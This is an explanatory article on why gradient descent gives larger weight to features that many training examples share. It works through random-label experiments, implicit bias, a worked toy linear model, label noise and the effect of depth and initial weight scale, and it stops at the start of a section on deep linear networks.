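# Why gradient descent favours features that many training examples share

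## What is the puzzle, and what counts as a shared feature?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as "cow" or "no cow". The weights determine which output each input produces. To train a network, engineers collect examples with known right answers, called labels, and adjust the weights until the network's outputs match them, almost always using some form of gradient descent. The trained network is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also gives correct answers for photographs outside the training set.

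Generalisation is hard to explain because networks often have enough weights to store the answer to every training photograph separately. A network that did only this would score perfectly in training but do no better than guessing on new photographs. Gradient descent could produce such a network, but on ordinary data it usually does not. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, attribute this to the way gradient descent combines training examples, which gives larger updates to patterns that many examples share than to patterns found in only one.

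### One step of gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error. The loss on an example is a number that is close to zero when the network's output matches the label and grows as the two move apart, and the training loss is the average over all the examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2024), in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, write the step as

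θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the training loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the step size or learning rate. Since the loss is an average over examples, so is its gradient. With m training examples, and with gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i alone, the same step becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η × (1/m) × [g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ]

Each gᵢ is a per-example gradient. Its negative is the change in the weights that would lower the loss on that one example fastest, and the actual step is the average of these changes. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that the training examples interact only through this average, so if learning from one cow helps a network recognise another, it must do so there.

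Averaging over a million photographs at every step takes a lot of computation, so in practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which averages over a new small random batch of examples each step. A single batch gives a noisy estimate of the full average, but the argument about shared patterns still applies, with the expected gradient in place of the exact one.

A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training examples in many different ways, including by memorising them. The usual rule of thumb is that it has many more parameters than examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct examples of d numbers each. Their construction reduces each example to a single number, sorts the examples by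 that number, and gives each example its own unit, which switches on just below the example's number. Working upwards, one can set each unit's output weight to remove the remaining error on its own example without changing the outputs for earlier examples. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 102,352 weights.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter count a poor proxy for a model's complexity and notes that many large language models are not overparameterised.

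### The random-label experiment

A network might be able to memorise its training set in principle, but gradient descent might never find the weights to do it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would. They trained several common network designs on CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as ships, frogs and horses. Then they replaced every training label with a class drawn at random and trained the same designs again, keeping the learning-rate schedule and other settings the same. A random label is unrelated to the image, so a network can get it right only by memorising it. They ran the same comparison on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

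| Network and data | True labels, training accuracy | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

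Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carried over to new images. Yet they fitted their training data almost as well as networks trained on the true labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure random noise. When the experimenters randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the fraction. The networks were evidently learning from the remaining signal while also memorising the wrong labels.

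The table shows runs without explicit regularisation, meaning anything engineers add to training to discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights (weight decay). Adding weight decay and randomly cropping the training images raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the full set of regularisers added about 18 percentage points to accuracy, but the network still reached 59.80% without them, far above chance. Inception V3 also fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels even with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. Overall, regularisers seem to be more a tuning aid than the main reason networks generalise.

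These results are a problem for explanations based on capacity, which is roughly the range of different labellings that a class of models can fit. In classical learning theory, low capacity guarantees that training error is close to error on new data. The small Inception network's training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by about 14 percentage points on true labels and about 90 on random ones. Its capacity is the same in both cases, so capacity cannot explain the difference.

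Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why it does not work either to say that the network's "effective" capacity is low because gradient descent reaches only a small part of what the network could express. If the reachable set were small, training error and test error would have to stay close together. With random labels, test error must be high, yet training error was nearly zero. This does not contradict the classical theorems, because their conditions do not hold for these networks and they therefore offer no guarantee in either direction.

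Some researchers find the experiment less puzzling. Wilson reproduces the version with partly wrong labels using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that involves no neural network. Similarly, a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that discourages higher powers can fit a sensible curve to structured data and can also fit pure noise exactly. On this view, the result requires only a flexible model that favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others. This is a persuasive argument that neural networks are not unique. However, the polynomial favours some solutions because someone added a penalty term, and the networks in the table had no such term.

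Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some fitting solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty that favours them. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys what mathematicians have proved about it. The clearest case is linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the weights start at zero, every step adds some multiple of a training example to them, so the final weights are a combination of training examples. When there are at least as many weights as examples and the examples are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every label. Gradient descent finds this solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the fitting solutions, even though the loss contains no term for the size of the weights.

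Small weights do not fully explain low test error, even for linear models. On a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm of this solution (the square root of the sum of squared weights) from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

### Shared, rare and example-specific features

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that is relevant to the task, or more formally as the result of applying some function to the input. For example, whether a photograph contains a cow's head is a feature, and so is the brightness of its top left pixel if the task depends on it.

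*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives an example that helps sort features by how common they are. The task is to detect whether a photograph contains a cow, and most of the cows in the training photographs face right. Suppose that 480 of 1,000 training photographs show a cow facing right, 20 show a cow facing left, and 500 show no cow.

The right-facing view is a shared feature, a property that occurs in many training examples and points to the same label in most of them. The left-facing view is a rare feature, which is just as reliable a sign of a cow but appears in only a small fraction of the examples. Each photograph also has its own pixel noise, an example-specific feature that can help to fit that photograph but is useless for any other. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) builds its mathematical model from the same three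 components, which it calls common features, rare features and noise vectors.

A network can therefore fit the 20 left-facing cows in two ways. It can learn what a cow looks like from that side, or it can attach the label "cow" to the speckle in each of the 20 photographs. The second way is memorisation, which means fitting a training example through features specific to that example, so that the fit does not carry over to new examples. Training accuracy is 100% either way, so only a test on a new photograph of a left-facing cow would show which way the network had used.

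A shared feature can be the wrong one for a model to learn. For example, most photographs of cows also contain grass, and grass may be as common in the training set as cows.

Some properties that examples have in common also don't count as shared for gradient descent. All 500 cow photographs have the property "is one of the 500 cow photographs in the training set", which is a function of the input too, but a network that computed it would be memorising the list. A property counts as shared only if the examples have it in a form that pushes the same weights in the same direction. Chatterjee and Zielinski call this agreement between per-example gradients coherence. It depends on the network as well as on the photographs.

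### Faster growth, simplicity and memorisation

The claim to examine is that when gradient descent trains an overparameterised network from small initial weights, the weight on a shared feature grows faster than the weight on an example-specific feature of similar strength. The proposed reason is that every example containing the shared feature pushes its weight in the same direction. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the shared feature should therefore account for more of the fit than the example-specific one. The claim is limited to features of similar strength because a very strong noise pattern in one photograph can produce a larger gradient than a faint pattern in several.

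The claim also applies to the random-label result. If the 1,000 photographs get random labels, about 240 of the right-facing cows will be labelled "cow" and about 240 "no cow". Their pushes on the weight for the right-facing view mostly cancel, leaving the speckle to fit the labels with. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe this as fitting the examples case by case.

People often conflate this claim with the claim that gradient descent finds simple functions. Simplicity concerns how complicated a feature is to compute, whereas sharing concerns how many training examples contain it, and a feature can be simple without being widely shared, or the reverse. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. One was the value of a single digit, and the other was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. Both features applied to every example, so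 a count of examples could not have predicted a difference between them. The network learned both perfectly, but the simpler feature took up far more of the variation in its internal activity. How common a feature was in training also made a difference, separately from its complexity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme case, also not predictable from example counts, in which networks relied only on the simplest of several features that predicted the label equally well.

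The two influences can also trade off against each other. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as choosing the rule that minimises the length of the rule's description plus N times the average excess code length per example, where N is the number of training examples. A short, rough rule gives the lowest total when there are few examples, but with many examples a longer rule does better because its accuracy saves more than its extra length adds. In this model, the network chooses a complicated pattern if enough examples make use of it.

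Networks can still memorise individual examples. The weights on example-specific features also grow, but more slowly, and they may be the only way to fit an unusual photograph. Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured this memorisation in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Their score for a training example is the probability that the network labels it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is left out. A right-facing cow would score near zero because the network can learn the same thing from the other 479, while a mislabelled photograph would score near one.

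The only left-facing cow in a collection might also score high, even if the network had learned something real from it, so the score captures somewhat more than memorisation through pixel noise. Computing it exactly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang estimated it for ImageNet from 2,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the images. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a random set of the same size, which suggests that many of them were unusual but informative pictures rather than errors.

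## Why does the weight on a shared feature grow faster?

The weight on a shared feature grows faster even in a model with only six weights, which is small enough to follow by hand, unlike a photograph classifier. Chatterjee and Zielinski built a toy dataset to show this, with four training examples and one test example, each a list of six numbers. The sixth number is a feature that all the examples share. Each of the other five is a private feature, which is nonzero in only one example, like the speckle in a single photograph. The model is linear, so its output is the sum of the six numbers, each multiplied by its own weight.

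Two of the training examples have the label 1 and two have the label −1, and each example's nonzero features have the same sign as its label. Flipping the signs of both an example's features and its label does not change the loss of a linear model, so we can treat every label as 1. The first example is then (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the second is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and so on.

### Four pushes and their average

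Let c be the weight on the shared feature and pᵢ the weight on the private feature of example i. The output for example i is pᵢ + c, and the error is r = 1 − pᵢ − c. The loss is half the squared error, so each example changes the weights in proportion to its negative gradient, which is r multiplied by the example's features. All the weights start at zero and the examples differ only in which private feature they have, so r is the same for all four throughout training.

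| | Push on p₁ | Push on p₂ | Push on p₃ | Push on p₄ | Push on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | r | 0 | 0 | 0 | r |
| Example 2 | 0 | r | 0 | 0 | r |
| Example 3 | 0 | 0 | r | 0 | r |
| Example 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | r | r |
| Average | r/4 | r/4 | r/4 | r/4 | r |

All four examples push the shared weight by r, so the average push is also r. Each private weight gets a push of r from one example and zero from the other three, so its average push is r/4. The shared weight therefore moves four times as far at every step. With a step size of 0.1, the shared weight is at 0.1 after the first step and each private weight is at 0.025. After ten steps, they are at about 0.59 and 0.15.

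Since c is always four times p, the end point follows directly. Training stops when the error is zero, which means p + c = 1, so c = 0.8 and p = 0.2. With m training examples instead of four, the same argument gives

c = m/(m + 1) and p = 1/(m + 1)

The fifth example has a private feature that never occurred in training, so the weight on that feature is still zero. The model's output for it is 0.8, which has the right sign and is close to the label. Chatterjee and Zielinski also trained the model on a "random" version of the data in which the sixth number is always zero, so each private weight has to grow to 1. The model fits the four training examples just as well, but its output for the fifth is 0.

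The final value of the shared weight also depends little on any one example. If one of the four training examples is missing, the shared weight ends at 0.75 instead of 0.8, while that example's private weight stays at 0 instead of reaching 0.2. With 1,000 examples, removing one changes the shared weight by about a millionth. Chatterjee and Zielinski base their account of generalisation on this stability. A weight that would have grown whichever examples were in the training set is likely to be useful for examples outside it.

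### Minimum norm

Many other weights fit the toy data. Any value of c will do, as long as each private weight makes up the difference, 1 − c. The sum of squared weights is then

m(1 − c)² + c²

which is smallest at c = m/(m + 1), exactly where gradient descent stops. For the four examples the minimum is 0.8. Pure memorisation, with c = 0, has a sum of 4. Raising the shared weight slightly lets all four private weights fall by the same amount, so a fit that relies on the shared feature needs less weight overall.

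The solution with c = 1 and no private weights would predict new examples perfectly, but its sum of squares is 1, which is above the minimum, so gradient descent does not reach it. A small amount of memorisation remains even in this ideal case, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows.

The match with the minimum-norm solution is no accident of the toy data, but a case of the result that Zhang and colleagues explained for linear regression. Sutherland (2024), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, derives a formula for the end point. If X is the matrix with one example per row and y the list of labels, the only fitting solution that training can reach from zero is

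w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The formula does not depend on the step size or on whether each step uses the whole dataset or a batch. In the toy data, each example adds the same amount to its private weight as to the shared weight, so c always equals the sum of the private weights.

The result identifies the fit that training would reach, but does not guarantee that training reaches one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states the result conditionally because these can be separate questions for neural networks. The result also depends on the initial weights. Gradient descent that starts from nonzero weights ends at the fitting solution nearest to them. If the private weights start at 1 and the shared weight at 0, the loss and its gradient are already zero, so the weights never change and the model keeps its memorised solution. This is why the claim about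 shared features specifies small initial weights.

*From Approximation to Emergence* also compares gradient descent with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. As the penalty shrinks to zero, ridge regression approaches the same minimum-norm solution. A linear model trained from weights of zero therefore behaves as if it had a vanishingly weak penalty, whereas Wilson's polynomial needed an explicit one to favour sensible curves.

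### Maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, the logistic loss or its version for many classes, cross-entropy. For labels of 1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the label times the output. This loss is never zero. Once the model classifies every example correctly, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and there is no final solution to compare with the minimum-norm one. But the class depends only on the sign of the output, which is determined by the ratios between the weights.

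Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that these ratios converge. If a linear model can classify a dataset perfectly and the step size is small enough, the weights approach the direction of the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary between the classes lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Equivalently, this solution has the smallest sum of squared weights for which u is at least 1 on every example. The weights approach this direction because the gradient from an example shrinks exponentially as u grows, so late in training almost all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors.

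In the toy data, p + c must be at least 1 for each example. Exceeding 1 would only add weight, so the best solution has p + c = 1 exactly. This is the same problem as before, so the shared weight is again four times each private weight.

The two solutions agree whenever every training example is a support vector, as *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) shows. This is common when there are many more features than examples. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) found that it usually happens in sufficiently overparameterised models, and *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) proved it under weaker conditions.

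With the logistic loss, unlike the squared loss, the starting point eventually stops mattering. A model that began with private weights of 1 and a shared weight of 0 would still drift towards the four-to-one ratio, but extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically falls in proportion to 1/log(t), while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. A model that starts out memorising could keep doing so for any realistic length of training.

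### One wrong label

Now suppose that the fourth example has the wrong label, −1 instead of 1, while its features stay the same. A perfect fit requires pᵢ + c = 1 for the first three examples and p₄ + c = −1 for the fourth. Adding the four equations gives p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + 4c = 2. The private weights still add up to c, so 5c = 2 and c = 0.4. The first three private weights are then 0.6 and the fourth is −1.4.

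| Training data | Shared weight | Private weights | Sum of squared weights | Output for a new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels right | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One label wrong | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, −1.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Two labels wrong | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 | 0 |

The model has fitted the wrong label perfectly, yet it still classifies a new example correctly, because it memorised the exception through a private feature that the new example lacks. With f wrong labels among m, the shared weight ends at (m − 2f)/(m + 1), which is positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the shared weight is again about 0.4. In photographs, unlike in the toy data, the speckle in a new example overlaps slightly with the speckle in the old ones, so large private weights can disturb the output for new examples too.

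The wrong label also separates the two kinds of learning in time. The similarity matrix of the examples (also called the Gram matrix) has an entry for each pair, found by multiplying their features together and adding up. In the toy data, each example has a similarity of 2 with itself and 1 with every other. If K is this matrix and e the list of errors, one training step changes the errors to

e − (η/m)Ke

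If K only multiplies a pattern of errors by a number, the pattern is an eigenvector of K and the number is its eigenvalue. Each step shrinks such a pattern without changing its shape, and a larger eigenvalue makes it shrink faster. K multiplies the errors by m + 1 when they are all equal and by 1 when they add up to zero. Gradient descent therefore fits the part of the labels on which the examples agree at m + 1 times the rate of the rest.

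For the labels 1, 1, 1 and −1, the agreeing part is their average, 0.5 for every example, and the remainder is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the error in the agreeing part shrinks by 12.5% per step and halves in about five steps. The error in the remainder shrinks by 2.5% per step and takes about 27 steps to halve. The remainder adds up to zero, so it has no net effect on the shared weight, and only the private weights fit it. For the first 12 steps, the output for the mislabelled example is positive, which matches its true class. From the 13th step, the output is negative and moves towards the wrong label of −1.

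*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. The data come from two clusters of points, with slightly fewer dimensions than examples, and random labels replace some of the true ones. A linear classifier trained on the logistic loss first gets better at predicting the true classes of the mislabelled examples and later memorises their wrong labels. At the start, all the examples push about equally hard, so the correctly labelled majority sets the direction. As the model fits the majority, their errors shrink and they push less, until the mislabelled examples dominate. The toy model shows this too. Late in training, the error on the mislabelled example is three times that on each of the others, so its push on the shared weight cancels theirs and the weight stays at 0.4. Liu and colleagues saw the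 same two phases in a ResNet-34, an image network with 34 layers, after flipping 40% of the labels in CIFAR10.

The eigenvalue calculation also extends to some neural networks. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) trained only the first layer of networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted sum if positive and zero otherwise. When this layer is extremely wide, the errors shrink almost exactly as in the linear model, with a similarity matrix based on the angles between inputs. On pairs of classes from CIFAR and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, which explains why networks take longer to fit them.

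Arora and colleagues also derived a limit on test error from how far the weights must move to fit the labels. In their experiments, this measure of distance and the test error rose roughly together as the share of random labels increased. The corresponding measure in the toy model is the sum of squared weights, which one wrong label raises from 0.8 to 3.2.

### Frequency times squared size

So far, the shared and private features have had the same size. Suppose instead that the shared feature has the value s in each of k examples, while each private feature still has the value 1. An example's push on the shared weight is now s times its error, so the shared weight grows ks times as fast as a private one. Its contribution to the output is the weight times the feature's value, which brings in s a second time. The contributions of the shared and private features therefore grow in the ratio

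ks² to 1

and at the end of training the shared feature accounts for ks²/(1 + ks²) of the fit. This is the toy result again when s = 1. A feature shared by four examples but half the size of the private ones scores 4 × 0.25 = 1, so it supplies only half the fit. A feature one tenth the size would need 100 examples to do as well. How often a feature occurs matters, but size can outweigh it.

If the private feature has size q instead of 1, the ratio is ks² to q². For pixel noise, q can be large even when the noise in each input is small, because the squares add up over many inputs. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 numbers, so noise of 0.1 in each makes q² about 24. If each view of a cow is a feature of size 1, the ratio would be about 20 to 1 for the right-facing view, which has 480 photographs. For the left-facing view, which has only 20, it would be about 20 to 24, slightly in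 favour of the noise.

*Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (Larsson, 2026) analyses the same trade-off for two features that are either present or absent. The average error in each weight shrinks at a rate proportional to the feature's variance, which for a rare feature is close to its frequency times its squared size. The variance is 0.25 for a feature present in half the examples and about 0.02 for one present in 2%, so the model learns the common one about 13 times as fast.

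Engineers can cancel this difference by standardising the features, which means dividing each by its standard deviation. This makes the common feature twice as large and the rare one about seven times as large, so the model learns both at the same rate. But the weight on the rare feature also responds more strongly to noise in the labels. If the weight on the common feature learns at the same speed either way, standardising makes the weight on the rare feature learn about 13 times faster but multiplies the variance of the noise added to it at each step by about 160.

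Larsson therefore compared the two methods after tuning the step size and stopping time separately for each, with a training budget in which the rare feature appeared roughly one to four times. On examples containing the rare feature, standardising the features gave lower error when the rare feature had the stronger effect on the label, and leaving them alone gave lower error when the common feature did. The model had only two weights and was trained on each example once, so the result concerns learning speed, not memorisation.

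Fast-growing features can also stop slower ones from growing. The private weights in the toy model would reach 1 if they had to fit the data alone, but they stop at 0.2 because the shared weight has removed most of the error that made them grow. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this gradient starvation and describes an experiment in which every dog picture was made brighter and every cat picture darker. The network learned brightness and failed to learn features such as whiskers, which were still in the pictures but far less frequent.

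### What carries over to ReLU networks

The very wide networks of Arora and colleagues are an easy case because they behave almost like linear models. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, instead trained models with only one or two ReLU units, using the squared loss on high-dimensional random inputs. In the two-unit model, one unit adds to the output and the other subtracts from it. When training starts from small weights that make both units active on every example, the adding unit ends up fitting all the examples with positive labels and the subtracting unit all those with negative labels. Each unit eventually does ordinary linear regression on its own group.

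If the units divided the toy data in this way, each would have two examples, so m would be 2 instead of 4. The shared weight in each unit would end at 2/3 and the private weights at 1/3. The shared weight would still be larger, but by less, because an example can change a unit's weights only while it activates the unit.

Lai and colleagues also proved that, for such a model, the final weights are close but not equal to the minimum-norm solution. The gap is of order √(n/V), where n is the number of examples and V is the total variance of the inputs, so it shrinks as the dimension grows. But for nearly orthogonal examples, the minimum-norm weights shrink at the same rate, so the gap doesn't necessarily become small relative to the weights.

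The proof also requires the similarity between any two examples to be very small compared with their squared length. The toy examples fail this condition, since their similarity is 1 and their squared length is only 2. If all n examples shared a feature of size s, they could meet the fixed-input version of the condition only if ns² were well below 1, and by the rule above the shared feature would then contribute less than the private ones. The theorem therefore supports the minimum-norm picture for small ReLU models but does not cover the case where a shared feature dominates.

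*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) proves that gradient descent does not end at the minimum-norm solution in wide networks that learn their own features, so the minimum-norm explanation does not hold for them. Chatterjee and Zielinski had anticipated this difficulty and prefer to explain generalisation by the averaging of per-example gradients, which happens at every step whether or not the final weights have the smallest norm. Their argument applies more widely but is less precise. It predicts which weight changes will be larger at a given step, but gives no formula like m/(m + 1) for how much of a deep network's final fit will come from the shared feature.

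## What do additional layers do to the preference?

In the single-layer toy model, the shared weight grew four times as fast as each private weight. This ratio stayed fixed throughout training because the push on a weight depended only on the error and the features. In a network with several layers, the push on a weight also depends on the other weights along the path from input to output. A weight that has already grown makes the weights connected to it grow faster, which can turn a small early advantage into a very large one.

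### Products of two weights

Chatterjee and Zielinski added a layer to the toy model by replacing each weight with a product of two factors, u and w, and kept everything else the same. Each example now changes u in proportion to its error times the feature times w, and changes w in proportion to its error times the feature times u. Each factor's gradient is thus proportional to the other factor, which Chatterjee and Zielinski call a positive feedback loop. If both factors are zero, neither can change, so all the factors started at 0.01.

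Two factors that start equal stay equal. Let a be either factor of the shared weight and b either factor of a private weight. As before, averaging over m examples keeps the whole push on the shared weight but only 1/m of the push on a private weight. For small steps, the factors change at the rates

da/dt = r × a and db/dt = (r/m) × b

where r is the error and t is the number of steps times the step size. Both factors grow by compounding, but the logarithm of b rises at 1/m of the rate for a. If a has grown by a factor of G, then b has grown by only

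G^(1/m)

which is the mth root of G. The effective weights are the squares of the factors, so the same rule holds for them.

With four examples and every factor starting at 0.01, the shared factor grows about 100-fold, to almost 1. Each private factor grows by the fourth root of 100, about 3.2, and ends near 0.032. After squaring, the effective weights are 0.999 for the shared feature and 0.001 for each private one, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in the single-layer model, so almost no memorisation remains.

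The drawback is that the product model learns slowly at first. With a step size of 0.1, the shared weight after ten steps is 0.59 in the single-layer model but still below 0.001 in the product model, where it takes nearly 50 steps to reach 0.5.

The gain also depends on starting small. If all the factors start at 0.5, every effective weight starts at 0.25 and the output is already halfway to its target. The shared weight then grows only 2.7-fold, and each private weight grows by the fourth root of that, about 1.3-fold. The shared weight ends near 0.68 and the private weights near 0.32, so the model memorises more than the single-layer one did. If the factors start at 1, the output starts at twice its target and every example pushes the shared weight down. The shared weight therefore shrinks faster than the private weights, for the same reason it grew faster before, and ends at 0.28, while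 the private weights end at 0.72.

### Rich and lazy regimes

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses how the starting scale affects the solution. In its model, each effective weight is the difference between two squares that start equal, so the output starts at zero whatever the scale. This removes the head start that the private weights had in the last two examples.

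In the rich regime, the starting weights are small and have to grow many times over to fit the data, and the feedback between them changes greatly during training. In the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, the starting weights are large enough that a tiny relative change in each is enough to fit the data. The multipliers in the feedback then stay almost constant, and the network trains like a linear model with fixed features.

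Woodworth and colleagues proved that the lazy limit of their model is the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, the same one that a single layer reaches. The rich limit is instead the fitting solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the toy data, this sum is

c + m(1 − c)

for a shared weight c between 0 and 1. It is smallest at c = 1, the solution without private weights that a single layer does not reach.

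The next table applies both two-layer models to the four toy examples, again for small steps.

| Starting value of each factor | Simple product: shared, private | Difference of squares: shared, private |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.999, 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.97, 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.80, 0.20 |

Wrong labels also reduce the shared weight less in the rich regime. When one of the four labels was wrong, the single layer's shared weight fell from 0.8 to 0.4. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights keeps the shared weight at 1, gives the mislabelled example a private weight of −2 and leaves the other private weights at zero. From a start of 0.01, the difference model comes close to this solution, with a shared weight of about 0.94. With 300 wrong labels among 1,000, its shared weight is about 0.99, compared with 0.4 for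 the single layer. The difference model still memorises every wrong label, but doing so barely changes its shared weight.

How small the starting values must be depends on the number of layers. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) asked when a linear model learns one effective weight almost completely before it learns much of a slightly smaller one. Suppose the target values differ by 10%, and the larger weight should be 90% learned before the smaller one is 10% learned. Their bounds imply that a two-layer model must start at no more than about a ten-billionth of the smaller target, while a ten-millionth is small enough for a three-layer model.

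In the toy model, a third layer strengthens the preference for shared features. If each weight is a product of three factors, the gradient on one factor is proportional to the product of the other two, so even the factor's percentage growth rate rises as the weight grows. With four examples, a private factor that starts near zero grows by less than a third before the shared weight has fitted the data. If the effective weights start at 0.0001, the private ones end near 0.0002, compared with 0.001 with two layers.

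Most of these proofs describe training with infinitely small steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the result about small starting weights to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent, for any number of layers. Finite steps act like a change in the starting weights, and this effect vanishes as the steps shrink.

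Woodworth and colleagues also varied the starting scale in a nonlinear network, training a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on the MNIST digits and multiplying its usual starting weights by different amounts. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% when the multiplier was 2 or less and about 2.4% when it was 50 or more. Training only the output layer, with the hidden layer frozen at its random start, gave 2.7%, so the lazy networks with large multipliers gained little from being able to change their features.

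A multiplier of 1, the standard setting, lies just outside the lazy regime. Networks used in practice may therefore get some of the benefit of small weights without the very slow start, but they do not necessarily reach the rich limit. In the matrix models that Woodworth and colleagues studied, a wider network is lazier if the size of its starting output stays the same.

### A rival neuron with a head start

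In the product model, each feature has its own path to the output. Chatterjee and Zielinski also built a network with two linear hidden neurons, in which features share paths. A learning neuron receives all six features of the toy data, while a memorising neuron receives only the five private ones. Each neuron's output is then multiplied by its own output weight.

All four examples push each output weight in the same direction, even the memorising neuron's, so counting how many examples agree on an output weight cannot show which neuron will generalise. The difference comes from the input weights in the layer below. Early in training, a neuron's input and output weights speed up each other's growth. With m examples, the memorising neuron's weights grow at a rate proportional to √(1/m), which is 0.5 for four examples. The learning neuron also has the shared feature, so its rate is proportional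 to √(1 + 1/m), or about 1.12. When all the weights started at 0.01, the learning neuron soon dominated.

Chatterjee and Zielinski then gave the memorising neuron a head start by raising its initial output weight to 0.1 or 0.2. The learning neuron still overtook it. With large enough starting values, the learning neuron no longer did so, and the network generalised poorly.

For small steps, the equations of this network have an exact solution, which shows where the change happens. When the memorising neuron has a head start of 0.2, its output weight ends at about 0.70 and the learning neuron's at about 0.83, and the learning neuron supplies about 77% of the fit. With a head start of about 0.33, each neuron supplies half. If the memorising neuron's output weight starts at 1, a hundred times the rest, it fits the data before the learning neuron has grown much, and the learning neuron supplies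 only 2%. Further training doesn't correct this because no error remains.

In this example, the second layer helps select the better neuron, but it does not make that neuron rely more on the shared feature. The same output weight multiplies the gradients of all that neuron's input weights, so the shared weight still grows four times as fast as each private one, as it does in a single layer. The network's output for a new example is therefore about 0.8 rather than 0.999, even when the rival neuron has no head start.

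### Strong modes first

In an ordinary network, every input connects to every hidden unit, and there may be many outputs. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how training proceeds in deep linear networks, which have several such layers but no nonlinear units. These networks can represent only what a single layer can, but they learn it in a different order.

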